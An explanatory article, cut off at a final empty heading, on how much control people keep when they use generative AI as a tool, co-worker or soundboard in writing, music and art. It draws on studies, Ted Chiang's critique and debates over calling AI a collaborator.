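# Human control of generative AI in creative work: AI as tool, co-worker or soundboard

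## What do tool, co-worker and soundboard mean, and what counts as human control?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, music or video in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Writers, artists, musicians and designers have used it in large numbers since late 2022, when OpenAI released the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT. They use it in three broad ways. As a tool, it carries out decisions the person has already made. As a co-worker, it contributes decisions and material of its own. As a soundboard (often called a "sounding board"), it gives comments, questions or alternatives on work the person makes. The person keeps a different amount of control in each case, and artists, researchers and copyright lawyers disagree about how much a person should keep.

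Developers train generative AI programs on very large numbers of existing writings, photos, paintings and other works (Congressional Research Service, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, 2025). The US Copyright Office, quoted by the legal site HHR Art Law (2025), describes a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as a statistical model of the probability of the next word given all the words before it. To write a story, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the story ends. The text begins with the prompt, so the prompt steers what follows. Image and music generators also learn statistical regularities from many works, but in pixels and sound, and produce something new that fits the prompt. A ten-word prompt can yield a thousand-word story because the program fills in whatever the prompt left open, and most of the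 disagreement about control starts from this fact.

### One story, three models

A person can keep some stages of creative work and hand over others. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) divides creative writing into four steps: ideation (finding the idea), outlining, drafting and editing. The first two make up pre-production and the last two production. Pre-production is mostly about generating possibilities and production about organising and refining an existing idea, though each involves both. The same split fits an advertising campaign, where a team settles the concept and message before anyone shoots the film. It fits less well when later work reshapes the idea, as Hosanagar and Ahn concede. A novelist, for example, may not find out what the book is about until the third draft.

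Hosanagar and Ahn asked their student participants to write a 1,000-word story. A writer given that task might choose to write about a ferry pilot who finds his own name on a list of drowned passengers. Under the tool model, she comes up with the idea, works out the scenes and tells the program what each should contain and how it should sound. The program writes the scenes, and she corrects them or tells it what to correct. Under the co-worker model, she and the program trade ideas from the start. The program might propose that the list carries next year's date. She keeps that idea but rejects the ending it suggests, and they take turns drafting and revising. Under the soundboard model, she develops the idea, outlines, drafts and revises the story herself. She pastes in her outline or draft, and the program comments, for example, that the second scene repeats the first or that nothing explains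 why the pilot keeps the list secret. She decides what to change, if anything, and writes the changes.

Ghostwriting is often mistaken for one of these arrangements. *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, an experiment on advertising copy, defines a ghostwriter as a language model that takes the main role in generating the content, and a sounding board as one that gives feedback on content a person created. In ghostwriting, the person prompts, approves or edits. Hosanagar and Ahn tested an extreme version in which the program did all four steps and the instructions forbade participants to add their own ideas.

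| Step | Tool | Co-worker | Soundboard | Ghostwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Person | Both | Person, with AI comments | Mostly AI |
| Outlining | Person | Both | Person, with AI comments | Mostly AI |
| Drafting | AI, on the person's instructions | Both | Person, with AI comments | AI |
| Editing | Person, or AI on the person's instructions | Both | Person, with AI comments | AI or person; person approves |

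The drafting cell under "tool" is the one whose label may not fit. A ten-line outline leaves nearly every sentence undecided, so a program that drafts from it does more than carry out the writer's decisions. The word "tool" fits better the more closely the writer specifies and corrects the prose.

The software itself does not determine whether AI is a tool, co-worker or soundboard. Hosanagar and Ahn gave all their participants ChatGPT 3.5 and created three working arrangements through instructions alone. In the first, the AI led every step. In the second, the person came up with the ideas and outlined them unaided, and the AI did the drafting and editing. In the third, the two worked together throughout.

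People also switch between these views of AI within a single session. *When Teams Embrace AI* (2025), a workshop study of designers who wrote prompts together, builds on earlier research in which people alternated between accepting an AI's suggestions as a co-creator's and using it to support their own creation. Most of the designers saw the AI as something people guide, but they also took unexpected inspiration from it. The workshop probably encouraged them to see it as a tool, since the AI responded only when the group had agreed to prompt it.

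*TombWriter* (2026) presents a system for composing stories beat by beat with AI. After three days of use, all the participants it reports on called the AI a tool. One explained that a collaborator would have to bring its own ideas on an equal footing, whereas this program could not act without input. Another said, "Nobody says the hammer made the fence." Even a participant who liked to generate a lot of text and select from it felt that their own input drove the work. For these writers, too, the label depended on who makes the first move, and how much text the program produced hardly mattered. One of them called it a "creative discovery tool", valuable for perspectives a writer would not reach alone, which comes close to what other people mean by a co-worker.

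Product design still pushes users towards letting AI do the work. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026), a survey that grew out of a workshop at a large machine-learning conference, describes existing models and interfaces as "primarily designed for automation". When a chat window answers a one-line request with a finished story, ghostwriting is the easiest option, and a writer who wants a soundboard has to ask for one.

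### Measuring control

Control over a creative work is the power to start, direct, change and stop its making. *MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025), which reviews 172 papers, defines it similarly as "the power to determine, initiate, and direct the process of co-creation". Co-creation, or co-creativity, means that people and AI systems both contribute to one creative result. The paper divides control into three dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to choose one's own creative actions. Initiative is the ability to contribute unprompted. Authority is the power to make the decisions and direct the process. Each dimension ranges from full human control through shared control to full AI control, so a system can be plotted as a point in a cube with these three dimensions as its axes.

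Separating initiative from autonomy is useful because the AI can have one while the human has the other. Issak and colleagues imagine a drawing program that keeps suggesting ideas unprompted, while the human is free to accept, alter or ignore them. The AI has the initiative and the human has the autonomy. The reverse is true of a story generator that waits for a theme and then produces a text the user cannot adjust.

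They also coded six real systems. Reframer, a drawing program, is at the human end of all three dimensions. LuminAI, a virtual dance partner, and Shimon, a robot that improvises on the marimba, share all three with the human performer. This makes sense because improvisation leaves no finished object over which someone needs the final say. They coded ChatGPT as having shared autonomy but fully human initiative and authority, because it responds only when prompted and the user chooses what to include.

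That coding, which the researchers based on published descriptions of each system, records what a system permits, not how people use it. A writer who accepts ChatGPT's first draft unread therefore gets the same score as one who reworks every line. The coding also describes a chatbot that responds only when prompted. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out many steps by itself, would have a different position in the cube.

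In the ferry story, the tool model leaves autonomy, initiative and authority entirely or almost entirely with the writer. In the soundboard model, the program has autonomy only over its own comments, and the writer holds all authority over the text. Either can take the initiative, since some soundboards wait for a question and others volunteer remarks. Co-worker arrangements vary most. The writer and the program share autonomy by definition, but the writer may keep the final say or give up part of it, so two systems both labelled "collaborator" can differ completely on that point.

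*A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) looks more narrowly at what a person can do about the AI's contribution once it is in the work. It covers 62 papers from 2015 to 2023 and sorts the systems into three levels of control. With no control, the person cannot change or remove what the AI added. In one drawing system, the human and the AI could both add lines, but neither could erase any. With limited control, the person has some influence within bounds the AI sets, as when a writing program offers five possible continuations and the writer can only pick one. Lode Encoder, a tool for designing game levels, is also in this group because designers paint with pieces of AI-generated levels and have no ordinary editing tools. With full control, the person can change or delete anything the AI contributed, as in songwriting systems where users accept,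 edit or reject each suggested lyric or melody.

Singh and colleagues counted 28 papers at the level of no control, 16 at limited and 18 at full. The count for no control should not be applied to commercial products. The review excluded ordinary support tools by admitting only systems in which the AI actively contributes to the creation, and many of those systems are for improvised music, dance or theatre, where nobody can take back a note or a step. ChatGPT users can delete or rewrite its text, so by this scale every writer in the ferry example has full control, including the one who changes nothing.

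### Why "human-in-the-loop" says little

Both measures are based on what a person has the power to do, whether or not they do it. The term "human-in-the-loop" is even looser, covering any arrangement in which a person takes part in an automated process. It applies both to a writer who makes every choice and asks the program only to smooth the grammar, and to someone who types one line, skims the result and clicks "accept".

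Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition, which requires human input "at some level", and call it "sufficiently vague as to be practically meaningless". Their title, a play on "greenwashing", refers to making a system sound safe by mentioning a human without disclosing what the human does. They write about automated decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance, and some of their evidence does not apply to art. The large survey they cite, for example, found that combining people with AI lowered performance in decision tasks but raised it in creation tasks. Their complaint about vagueness does apply well to art, and so do their alternative questions. They would ask whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's contribution, and whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits to be told to proceed.

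The phrase "human in the loop" can cover arrangements with different results. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, participants in all three arrangements wrote the prompts and could accept or reject the output, but the approve-only group produced weaker stories and enjoyed the work less.

One way to define human control more exactly is to ask whether the process would deliver a result without the person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates constitutive input, which forms part of making a decision, from corrective input, which only vetoes, modifies or confirms something the system would have produced anyway. A writer's outline is constitutive, and an editor's sign-off on stories from an automated pipeline is corrective. A one-line prompt is harder to classify, because it is hardly a correction when there would be no story without it, but it leaves almost every choice to the program.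 Whether a contribution was necessary and how much of the work it settles are therefore separate questions.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five roles for the person using an AI agent, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission, and the paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem. An observer has an activity log and an off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets these roles beside an earlier scale that names the AI's role instead, and "consultant" means something different on each. An AI consultant contributes only when a human calls on it, much like a soundboard, whereas a user who is a consultant has handed planning and execution to the agent.

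Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *Material for Thought*, object to making the human a reviewer, even a conscientious one. They argue that research on people working with AI has mostly cast the human as a judge of whether the output is reliable enough to accept, which leaves little room for the human as creator. They propose treating generative AI as a medium that the artist shapes, observes, stirs and selects from, as a potter treats clay. The artist has to stir it because, in their account, generative AI tends towards convergence and resolution.

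### Where the roles came from

Classifications of the computer's role in creative work are older than generative AI. In 2005 the psychologist Todd Lubart listed four roles, which Kantosalo and Toivonen (2016) summarise. The nanny manages the user's time and takes over chores such as saving files. The pen-pal carries information between the artist and an audience or co-authors. The coach suggests techniques that stimulate creativity, and the colleague contributes new ideas in a dialogue or is creative itself. The colleague corresponds to today's co-worker. The coach resembles the soundboard, but it advises on how to work rather than responding to the work. Kantosalo and Toivonen complained that such classifications mostly treat the computer as a tool when it could be a creator in its own right.

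Their complaint reflects the ambitions of computational creativity, the research field that builds programs whose behaviour an unbiased observer would call creative. *God, Servant, Master or Friend?* (Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust, 2026) describes how the field has long arranged its systems on a line from creativity support tool, through co-creative collaborator, to autonomous creative entity. Some of the field's leading figures work on collaborators. Others prefer autonomous systems, including Simon Colton, who hoped that his program The Painting Fool would one day be taken seriously as an artist. Many in the field dismissed tools as territory for software like Photoshop, which now includes an image generator. The soundboard has no obvious place on this line, because systems are arranged by how much they create and a soundboard need not add a word to the finished work.

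Pease and colleagues treat all such labels as metaphors, and they want readers to ask who uses them and why. Their first example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In 2024 Altman insisted that AI systems are tools and not "creatures", and they read this as a way to counter efforts at regulation. In February 2026 he responded to criticism of AI's energy use by comparing AI to a person, remarking that training a human takes a lot of energy too.

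They find that other metaphors for AI have similar uses. Calling AI a thief gives large rights-holding companies legal leverage, but the artists whose work was used in training often receive little of the money. Calling it a parrot that merely predicts the next word lets people dismiss worries about lost creative work. Calling it a muse leaves the making and deciding to the human and encourages products built for inspiration, but the muse was historically a passive woman who inspired someone else's work. Critics of "collaborator" include Advait Sarkar, who argues that the word hides the human labour behind AI systems.

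Pease and colleagues find the partner metaphor promising, particularly a "humble" machine that leaves people more capable after they stop using it. Their own test applies to this choice too, because Ackerman created LyricStudio and MelodyStudio, songwriting platforms that the paper counts among the field's key co-creative systems.

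## Is a system steered by prompts a tool in the artist's hands?

People who call AI a tool are usually making a point about responsibility. A hammer has no aims, so the carpenter is responsible for how the fence turns out. By the same reasoning, an illustrator who uses an image generator gets all the credit for the picture and all the blame for its flaws. This view also suits the companies that sell generators, because it makes their customers responsible for bad pictures.

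Having no aims does not make something a tool, though. A vending machine has no aims, but pressing its button does not make someone a cook. Cybulski (2026), in *Commercial Generative AI as a Tool*, reduces several definitions of a tool to an external object "handled and controlled by a human operator" to extend natural abilities. Cybulski, a musician who builds his own instruments, thinks handling a tool takes some grasp of how it works, practised skill and a prior intention. Someone felling a tree has to know where to stand and which tree they want. The tool model therefore depends on control, and it is not obvious that typing one sentence and receiving a finished song counts as control.

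Generative systems also sometimes politely refuse a simple instruction, as *Beyond Obedient Tools* points out, whereas a paintbrush cannot refuse. Developers train models to decline certain requests, so a refusal reflects the developer's decision and does not show that the program has aims. But it does mean that the user is not the only person directing the work.

### Musicians who refused a collaborator

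Some musicians have drawn the line between tool and collaborator for themselves. Krol, Llano Rodriguez and Loor Paredes (2025), in *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design*, worked with 13 practising musicians (their participant lists add up to 14) on a composing system, from the first idea to a working version. In the first, three-hour workshop, five of the musicians wrote short pieces with each other and with Music Transformer, a model that re-harmonises what someone plays on a keyboard. Random cards gave them scenarios, such as a tarantula falling into the player's lap.

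The musicians objected strongly to the idea of AI as a collaborator. Several said that collaboration takes empathy and that machines lack it. One thought melody and chords should be left to the musician. Another was happy for a human partner to disagree but thought a machine had no right to an opinion. That musician would accept AI as "more of a tool, or completely a tool", and the group liked the idea of a tool that produced variations on music they had already written.

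Six other musicians explored this idea in a second workshop, and the researchers then built the tool. It hides some of the notes in the musician's piece and has another model, MusicBERT, predict replacements. Hiding more notes produces more variation. The musician chooses which bars to vary and which attributes of the notes, such as pitch or duration. Six people, three of them from the workshops, used it in their own workspaces for two weeks, 35 hours in all. They kept and reworked the fragments they liked and cut the rest. One songwriter said that little of the finished piece came from the system, which had supplied an idea to build on. Krol and colleagues think this filtering and refining let the musicians feel that the creative process was theirs.

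The refusal came from five formally trained people whom the researchers found through a university music faculty and their own contacts, so it is weak evidence about musicians in general. The musicians did accept a tool that they used by adjusting settings on music they had written, and none of them prompted for a song. One compared it with Udio, a service that generates complete pieces from limited input, and felt that working with small fragments put "more power in the hands of the composer". They also didn't want the system to obey them perfectly. A professional producer wrote in her journal that the greatest benefit was having to give up some control, because the system pushed her out of her habits.

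### Ten thousand choices and a hundred

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks prompts give too little control for art. In "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", a *New Yorker* essay from August 2024, he argued that art consists of many choices and a prompt contains few. In his example, if every word counts as one choice, a person who writes a 10,000-word story makes 10,000 choices, while a person who prompts for it in 100 words makes 100 and the program fills in the other 99 per cent. By the same count, the premise of the ferry story, "a ferry pilot finds his own name on a list of drowned passengers", contains 13 choices, or 1.3 per cent of those in a 1,000-word story.

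Counting each word as a choice is crude, because many words follow almost automatically from the ones before, and a premise settles far more than its length suggests. But the correction would have to be enormous to make the prompter responsible for most of the story. Better models do not weaken the argument either. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was writing poor poetry but considered the reason a mystery, whereas Chiang blamed the nature of the technology. A model that wrote superb poetry would prove Chiang wrong about quality, but the person prompting it would still have made only a hundred choices.

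Chiang gave a more technical version in a conversation that Erickson (2025) published as *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. He said a good interface offers as many degrees of freedom (things a user can vary independently) as the system it controls. A pilot's yoke has more degrees of freedom than a steering wheel because an aeroplane can move in more ways than a car. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel picture contains three million colour values, and Photoshop lets an artist change any of them, while a short prompt gives only rough control over the whole image. Chiang also wants an interface to be predictable, so that a practised user knows what each operation will do.

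Chiang compares prompting to using a library kiosk. Someone types in an idea for a book, and a librarian finds the closest existing one, changes the names and hands it over. He calls the requester a plagiarist, even if every book in the library is out of copyright. He grants that generators may not return anything so close to an original but thinks the ethics stay the same. This is the weakest step in his case. The kiosk user takes credit for a book that a particular author wrote. When the output matches no single book, the prompter may still be wrong to claim to have written it, but it is harder to say whose work they have passed off as their own.

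One reply is that serious users do not stop at one prompt. Arielli, in *On Vector Agency*, describes a user who generates a series of images, picks the best, refines the prompt and tries again. For Arielli, control rises gradually from prompting through curation and editing to tuning the model itself. In Chiang's terms, twenty rounds of 100-word instructions would contribute 2,000 choices to the 10,000-word story, and rewriting every sentence would supply the rest. Selection adds less than people might expect, because picking the best of 1,024 drafts conveys only as much information as picking one word from a list of 1,024. This comparison understates the judgement involved, since the selector weighs whole drafts, but it explains why curation alone can feel like little control. The US Copyright Office has concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone give too little control to make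 their writer the author.

Photography is a harder case for Chiang, because a photographer also gets a large output from a small action, without deciding where each leaf on a tree goes. But the photographer does choose the position, the moment, the light and which of many frames to print, and can look through the viewfinder before pressing the button. Someone who writes a prompt usually sees the image only after submitting it. So Chiang's demand for predictability distinguishes photography from prompting better than the number of choices does.

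Artists who use chance methods deliberately give up some control over detail. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by tossing coins and consulting the I Ching, an ancient Chinese divination text. Chiang does not object, because Dick then wrote the novel himself and the coins did not make him any faster. He would accept generative AI used in the same way, though he doubts that anyone needs such an expensive substitute for a tarot deck. He distinguishes between writers who take prompts from a device and those who give prompts to one. Max Ernst's decalcomania is harder to classify this way, because much of the visible picture comes from the physical process of pressing wet paint between two surfaces and peeling them apart.

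Chiang has not changed his position since. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities that he could not imagine a technology giving writers greater control over sentences. At Columbia University in spring 2026, he put more emphasis on time, as Columbia's Asian American Initiative reported in *Award-winning author Ted Chiang to Columbia students* (2026). He argued that art should take time because artists make their decisions while they work.

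### Control traded for convenience

Cybulski reaches a similar verdict on commercial generators by comparing them with instruments. He argues that the easier a tool is to operate, the less control it gives over the creative process. He calls this range the control–convenience spectrum, where convenience is how easily a newcomer can use the tool and control is how well the result matches what the user expected.

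Cybulski's best evidence is one device that he moved along the spectrum. The Dodecaudion, which his art collective panGenerator built in 2011, is a twelve-sided controller with a sensor on each face that measures how near the performer's hand is. It makes no sound until someone decides what the sensors should do. In one version, each face played a note of the chromatic scale, and performers had to hold their hands steady while avoiding the neighbouring notes. This version was very hard to play, and the music was dull. For a Spanish television show, Cybulski averaged all twelve sensors into one value that changed the volume and tone of a ready-made loop. Anyone could get a good sound at once, but without really playing. Two versions in between worked best. One restricted the notes to a scale, so that a stray hand could not hit a wrong one, and the other let the performer steer a partly automatic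 beat.

He thinks prompt-driven services such as Suno, which generates whole songs, belong at the convenience end with the television version, and therefore fail as tools for creative expression. Other instruments involve smaller trade-offs. Frets make a guitar easier to play in tune than the fretless cobza, a Romanian lute, but take away the slides between notes. An autoharp lets a beginner play chords by pressing levers, but the player loses direct contact with the strings.

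Cybulski himself raises the iteration objection, that a beginner can start with a vague request and arrive at a precise one by answering the program's questions. He replies that the beginner has spent time and learned something on the way, and so has given up some convenience for the extra control. This defends the rule well but weakens the verdict, because if a long exchange moves the user towards control, the spectrum ranks ways of using a system rather than the systems themselves. He more or less accepts this for Suno's advanced versions, which he says could become real tools for skilled users.

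Cybulski's definition of control also has a problem. A shopkeeper who wants any cheerful jingle and gets one has a result that perfectly matches expectations, with no effort. Control and convenience conflict only when someone wants something specific. Artists often do, so the rule may still hold where it matters most. But Cybulski derives it from his own practice and from comparing instruments, and nobody has measured it.

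Three Dolby researchers, writing in the Signal Processing Society's *Considering Generative AI in Art and Content Creation*, describe the same frustration among people who make films and sound, who are used to controls they can tune and automate and now have to coax a black-box tool to do its job. A designer's essay, *the gesture and the instruction*, describes a different loss. Designers think by moving elements around a canvas, it argues, and instructing an agent replaces that movement with a verbal description. On this view, a longer prompt would not restore what is missing, however many choices it contained.

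### If the program is a tool, who is the artist?

In *The AI Artist Paradox*, the designer Heydon Pickering (2026) argues that nobody can be an "AI artist", whatever one believes about the technology. If the generator is an automated process with no agency, a prompt merely triggers something other people devised, like the seed number that starts a random process. The generator is then the artwork, its maker is the artist and the person typing is a consumer. If the generator is an intelligence that makes creative decisions, it is the artist, and the person typing is a commissioner or curator.

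If the first half of this argument were right, it would seem to rule out pianists as artists too, since they also play a machine that somebody else designed. Pickering can answer that a piano determines very little of the music, but the makers of an image generator did not determine the picture either. Cybulski notes that neural networks remain black boxes even to the people who build them, and no engineer chose the ferry pilot's face. The conceptual artist Sol LeWitt, whom Cybulski quotes, wrote that "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art". LeWitt has a claim to the result because the idea is the artist's own, whereas a company that builds a general-purpose generator has no particular picture in mind. So even if the prompter has contributed too little to be the artist, the engineer is not necessarily the artist, and there may be none.

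The other half assumes that creative agency belongs to one party. Film directors count as artists even though their actors and camera operators also make creative decisions. Arielli likewise spreads agency across people, models, data and interfaces. Pickering's conclusion follows for someone who types a prompt and signs the output, but not for someone who also redraws half the picture.

### An artist who had his own software built

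Paul Freeman's residency at Calgary's Central Library is a useful test of these arguments. In *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, Heer (2026) met him there in August 2026, more than halfway through the ten-week residency. Since the mid-1990s, Freeman had made collages on photocopiers. He divided each piece into a grid, enlarged every segment and repeated the process until the work filled a wall, keeping the odd marks the machines introduced.

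Freeman's AI method is close to this. He starts with a small image, divides it into four and slowly expands each segment, generating many variations and making adjustments in Photoshop. Heer saw one small part of a very large work, a surreal close-up of insects. Freeman ran custom software on his own computer. He had never used a command line before, and had Claude write the software with some help from ChatGPT.

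Freeman meets Chiang's demand for choices much better than a person with one prompt. Five rounds of splitting each piece of the image into four would give him 1,024 segments, each with its own variations to accept or reject. He also gives up the convenience that Cybulski distrusts, and Cybulski recommends small, purpose-built systems over the large commercial ones. The Dolby researchers see filmmakers and producers also using AI-assisted coding to build tools that a trained eye or ear can shape directly. Pickering's dilemma gives no clear answer here. If the maker of the generator is the artist, Freeman has a claim, but so do the chatbots that wrote the code. But Freeman prompted for a program, then used it to work through the picture piece by piece.

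Heer thought the new work clearly came from the same mind as Freeman's previous thirty years of work. This is one visitor's judgement, but it is relevant evidence of Freeman's control, because a generator's default style would be unlikely to match Freeman's old photocopies. The same comparison cannot be made for a beginner with no earlier work.

The library had advertised for someone who would use AI "ethically as a collaborative partner in their creative process", although Freeman seems to have used it much more like a tool. Nearly 3,000 people signed a petition asking the library to halt the programme, which the mayor called a "terrible idea". A main complaint was that companies had trained their models on artists' work without consent, and illustrators were also losing commissions to generated images. Freeman's control over the pictures, however detailed, does not answer either objection.

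### When users stop seeing a tool

A system can also feel more or less like a tool as a person uses it. *When is a Tool a Tool?* (Lawton, Grace and Ibarrola, 2023) is an early study of this, using Reframer, a program in which a person and a model draw on the same sketch at the same time. The user types a prompt, and the model keeps adjusting the sketch's curves to fit the prompt better. The user can redraw a line or change the prompt at any moment, and the model works from the new version. According to the summary in *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (Menon, Jayaram and colleagues, 2026), users moved back and forth between treating Reframer as a collaborator and as a tool. A feature that helped at one point in the drawing got in the way at another, and sharing the initiative could feel unfamiliar and even "confronting".

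Grace and colleagues (2023), in *Agentive Collaboration with Creative AI*, describe two studies of Reframer from the same group. In the first, a researcher who was also a visual designer documented his own digital paintings, and sometimes credited an idea to the system more than to himself. In the second, seven practising designers tried Reframer. They found unexpected shapes and colours inspiring but missed the features of Illustrator, and would have used Reframer for early concepts and finished the work elsewhere. The group's model has two useful states, in which the system either contributes as a partner or stays out of the way like a tool. Interruptions and the user's strategies and expectations move people between these states.

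These reactions seem at odds with how Issak and colleagues coded Reframer, placing it at the human end for autonomy, initiative and authority. A person can apparently hold all the formal power over a drawing and still feel that someone else is drawing too.

Menon and colleagues found the same with a stricter design. Their program, Froggi-Draw, adds to a doodle only when the user asks, and the user sets how much it adds. Eight people drew with it daily for a week. One used it simply as a tool, asking for leaves growing out of a boot. Another found it "frustrating and disrespectful" when the program put something in the middle of the picture that could not be changed. That person later set it to add only a few abstract strokes, drew the scene around them and felt more ownership of the result. The pilot was small and had no comparison group, but it suggests that deciding when the AI acts does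 not give users enough control if they cannot predict or undo what it does.

How a product is presented also matters. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (2025) compares three writing systems with identical functions, one presented as an agent, one as a tool and one as magic. In interviews with 18 professional and amateur writers, the tool version changed where they expected to have control, while the agent version drew their attention to who had contributed the concepts.

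## Can generative AI be a co-worker in creative work?

People who call AI a co-worker claim that it supplies ideas the person did not have, does things nobody asked for and changes what the person is trying to make. In the ferry story, the writer might have been planning a ghost story, but when the program suggested next year's date for the list, it became a story about a man who thinks he knows when he will die.

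Coins and tarot cards can also supply ideas, so doing this isn't enough to make generative AI a co-worker. Initiative is harder to show, because a chatbot that waits for a prompt never acts first. The best evidence is a change in the person's aim, though a stranger's overheard remark can also change a writer's mind. The case for calling AI a co-worker is strongest when one system supplies ideas, takes the initiative and changes the person's aim, all in response to the particular work.

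### What people do with an AI partner

Wan, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied prewriting, the stage of finding and developing ideas before a first draft, in *It Felt Like Having a Second Mind*. They asked 15 students to work out a story in an assigned genre and then a slogan or film title for it, thinking aloud as they prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The students cycled through ideation, illumination (when a promising idea becomes clear) and implementation. They stayed dominant throughout, but the initiative shifted between them and the model. GPT-3 produced text only when a student submitted a prompt, so "initiative" probably means who steered the ideas at a given moment.

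A longer study gives a less flattering picture of AI as a partner. In spring 2024, 20 university students with little or no experience of music production took a ten-week course in which teams of four to six each released three songs made with AI tools. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2025) read the coursework and interviewed nine of the students for *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI*. One student described the AI as "a fifth person in the room", and one team named it Strawbae, to suit the band. By the end of term, a member of that team said it had been very hard to give AI that kind of character.

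The AI played little part in the early meetings, where the teams chose a theme and a story, but it had a great deal of influence after that. One student thought its first output had shaped 70 or 80 per cent of a whole song. The AI did change the direction of the work, but partly because the students were too inexperienced to judge the alternatives. One admitted that the team tended to go with whatever the AI gave them. The audio came as finished files that were hard to take apart. One student spent four or five hours editing chords, in part because the AI's music was in a key the band did not sing in. Another complained that AI material took over a song until it was "95% AI and 5% us".

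The students were also much blunter with the AI than with each other. They hesitated to criticise a bandmate's idea, whereas one found it easy to ignore 90 per cent of what the AI produced. This bluntness helped them keep control, but it is not how people usually treat a colleague. Many planned to rely more on themselves next time. The nine students were volunteers from one course, and they may have softened some of their answers because a member of the research team had been its teaching assistant.

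Designers working in pairs gave more specific reasons for not calling AI a partner. In *When Teams Embrace AI*, nine pairs of students and recent graduates used ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to design stage sets inspired by a Dylan Thomas poem. Most called the AI a tool because it could not join their discussions, grasp emotional nuance or share in decisions. When they wanted an opinion on an image, they asked each other. One designer thought a set of images had the wrong mood for the poem until her partner explained what she saw in the first one. Midjourney also drew a broken moon that nobody had asked for, and the pair kept it because they liked how it changed the atmosphere.

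Another pair had conflicting ideas and could not persuade each other. They had ChatGPT turn each idea into a story, then compared the stories and reached agreement. Here the AI helped two people collaborate, but it was not clearly a collaborator itself.

Calling AI a "teammate" sometimes refers to how carefully people treat its output. *To Use or to Refuse?*, a 2025 study of engineering design students, describes a team that ran one design prompt through four language models, then compared and questioned the answers together. For this reason, the paper counts the team as treating AI as a teammate. But the students did all the questioning, and they could have done the same with four reference books.

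### Objections to the word "collaboration"

The musicians in the previous section who refused an AI collaborator said that machines lack empathy. Evans, Robbins and Bryson give a different reason in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023). They argue that collaborators are, or at least behave as if they are, comparably capable of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility, and that current AI systems are not. They call these systems heteronomous, meaning that their direction comes from outside. A system may be largely independent in choosing means, but at least one human always chooses the ends, and that human's interests may differ from the user's. Most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employers, which makes AI at work an extension of capital, not labour.

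An agency that gives an illustrator an AI "colleague" might set it up to favour the house style. Even the AI's personality can be configured, whereas a manager can only choose a human colleague with a suitable personality. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), based on 1,258 people making advertisements with AI agents, treats the agent's personality as something to match to the human's.

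The requirement of similar status may be too strict. A composer can collaborate with a ten-year-old singer, who has much less skill and responsibility but can agree to take part, refuse for her own reasons and be proud of the result. In *Collaborating with Artificial Intelligence*, Chung (2026) requires that the parties be expressly willing and in a position to make decisions from the start, but also that they be comparably capable.

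Capability is the easiest of these conditions for AI to meet. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), groups of AI agents scored higher than human teams when five human judges rated their ideas. Chung objects that researchers focus on AI's capability and the human's willingness but leave out whether the AI is willing. A better model would not settle that question. Because it may lead to a larger debate about whether AI is conscious, Chung bases the objection on the history of debates about AI, research into how collaboration works and known misunderstandings of AI volition. The condition that AI take part in decisions from the start is easier to check, and the novice musicians' AI did not meet it, since the teams had chosen their themes largely without it.

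Sarkar (2023) has a different worry in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, one that would remain even if AI met all of Chung's conditions. With ordinary software such as Photoshop, programmers get pay and credit for building the tool, and designers get pay and credit for the pictures they make with it. Almost every AI system also depends on data labellers, who produce the examples it learns from. "Collaborate" literally means "labour together", so calling the AI a collaborator credits the machine with work that these people did. Many of them earn very little. Kenyan workers who helped train ChatGPT's filters for toxic content received less than two dollars an hour. Sarkar compares them with Antoine, an enslaved gardener in Louisiana who developed the papershell pecan. The nuts won an award in 1876, after a later owner of the plantation entered them in an exhibition.

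Sarkar concludes that "tool" is the more accurate and the fairer word. The accuracy argument is stronger. In Sarkar's own example, the tool model credits only the toolmaker and the user, so it would also leave out the labellers. Calling AI a tool keeps the labellers' credit from going to the machine but doesn't give it to them.

### Replies to the critics

One reply is to use a less demanding definition of collaboration. Wan and colleagues cite one from research on computer-supported work, in which collaborators understand each other's goals, manage tasks together and keep track of progress. It does not mention will or moral responsibility, so a system could satisfy it through behaviour alone. This makes the question easier to test, but it does not answer Evans and colleagues, who think will and moral responsibility are what matter between colleagues.

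*Beyond Obedient Tools* argues that AI is not a compliant extension of the user. It treats a creative session as a network that links the designer, the AI system, the unfinished work, the designer's shifting goals, and the platform and culture around them. No part of this network has fixed control, and any part can redirect the others. The paper cites a study in which professional dancers sometimes let the virtual dance partner LuminAI lead. Its own example is an album cover made with the image generator DALL·E 3. When the design came to include a trademarked emblem, the system declined to draw it and offered a generic geometric shape. The designer accepted, and later versions explored the size and curve of that shape.

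The refusal changed what the designer was making. But it came from a policy about rights, so it also fits Evans and colleagues' description of a machine whose goals were chosen by someone other than the user. The example comes from a single session that the researchers ran to demonstrate their method. It is a good reason to stop calling AI an obedient tool, but a much weaker reason to call it a co-author. An AI system can influence a work as much as a co-worker would without bearing any responsibility for it, which leaves the person to answer for choices that were only partly hers.

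### Two experiments with AI as a teammate

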